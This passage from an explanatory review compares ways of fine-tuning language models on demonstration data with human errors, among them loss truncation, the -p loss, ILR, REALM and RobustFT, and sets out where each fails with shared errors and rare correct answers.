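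Loss is often a much weaker clue. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, examined five datasets of summaries and simplified texts. After one pass through the data, examples with unsupported facts had higher losses than the others, but the two groups overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. In one news dataset, the average losses were 0.049 and 0.043. Most words in a bad example are ordinary, and their low losses offset the high loss of one invented name or date when the loss is averaged over the example.

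Flores and Cohan therefore calculated the cutoff from only names, dates, numbers and similar terms. On medical summaries, this reduced the share of outputs with unsupported facts from 42.7% under the original method to 20.6%, but the outputs became much less similar to the experts' summaries. The new version was slightly worse than the original on three of the five datasets.

A newer approach reduces the influence of individual tokens to varying degrees. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) replace the usual loss for a token, −log p, with −p, which changes the push on the token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the egg example, the push for the mistaken "Two" (probability 0.01) falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. The push for "firm" (probability 0.25), which is a matter of taste, falls only from 0.75 to 0.19, so it is now larger than the push for the mistake.

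Whether the −p loss helps depends on how well the model's earlier training covered the subject. In mathematics, which it covered well, the loss raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.7% to 36.5%. In medicine it made little difference. On puzzles unlike anything in that training, the usual loss worked better, because the models gave nearly every correct token a low probability. The researchers didn't add errors to the data, so the gains may come more from preserving the model's existing skills than from ignoring mistakes. Yu and colleagues, who also used the −p loss in their work on wrong solutions, describe it as recently popularised.

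### Where each method fails

| | Errors that writers share | No record of who wrote what | Comparisons no better than chance | Rare good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILR | Keeps them if the people comparing share them too | Works | Fails | Keeps them if people recognise them |
| REALM | Can trust the wrong people | Can't run | Doesn't use comparisons | Trusts their authors less |
| RobustFT | Keeps them if the model agrees | Works | Doesn't use comparisons | May replace them |
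| Loss truncation | Tends to keep them | Works | Doesn't use comparisons | Tends to skip them |

Shared errors are the most serious problem because they can make the best writer look like the worst. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are each right 60% of the time and always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both paste in answers from the same AI model. B and C agree with each other on every question, and each agrees with A on 58% of them. The agreement formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A.

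REALM also learns from agreement, so it should have a similar weakness. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated annotators with predictable errors, and the average gain for the 250-million-parameter model fell from 10.5 points to 5.1 in the hardest setting. But each annotator had a different pattern of errors, so the experiment didn't test the effect of a shared mistaken belief.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* notes that classical methods for handling wrong labels need an error rate below one half. A set of demonstrations can meet that condition overall even if every answer on one topic is wrong.

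These methods can also suppress rare good answers. If the model has learned to give the mountain mistake a probability of 95% and the correct answer 5%, the mistake has a loss of 0.05 and the correct answer a loss of 3.0. Loss truncation would skip the correct answer, the only one that could have corrected the rest. REALM gives each person a single reliability per task, so it would reduce the influence of whoever wrote the correct answer, even on subjects where everyone agrees with them.

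The other two conditions are easier to check in advance. A developer who bought finished data without writers' names could use the vendor or batch instead, though this would hide differences between writers within the same vendor or batch. Before starting ILR, the developer can have people compare 100 pairs of answers for which an expert knows the better one. If they choose correctly about half the time, their comparisons are little better than blind replacement, which lowered performance in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

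A similar trial can help the developer choose between methods. They could plant 100 known errors in a batch, half of them unrelated and half repeating the same mistake, along with 50 correct but unusual answers from specialists, then count how many of the errors and how many of the specialists' answers each method removes. If a filter catches many errors but also flags good answers, the developer can send the flagged answers to an expert reviewer instead of deleting them.
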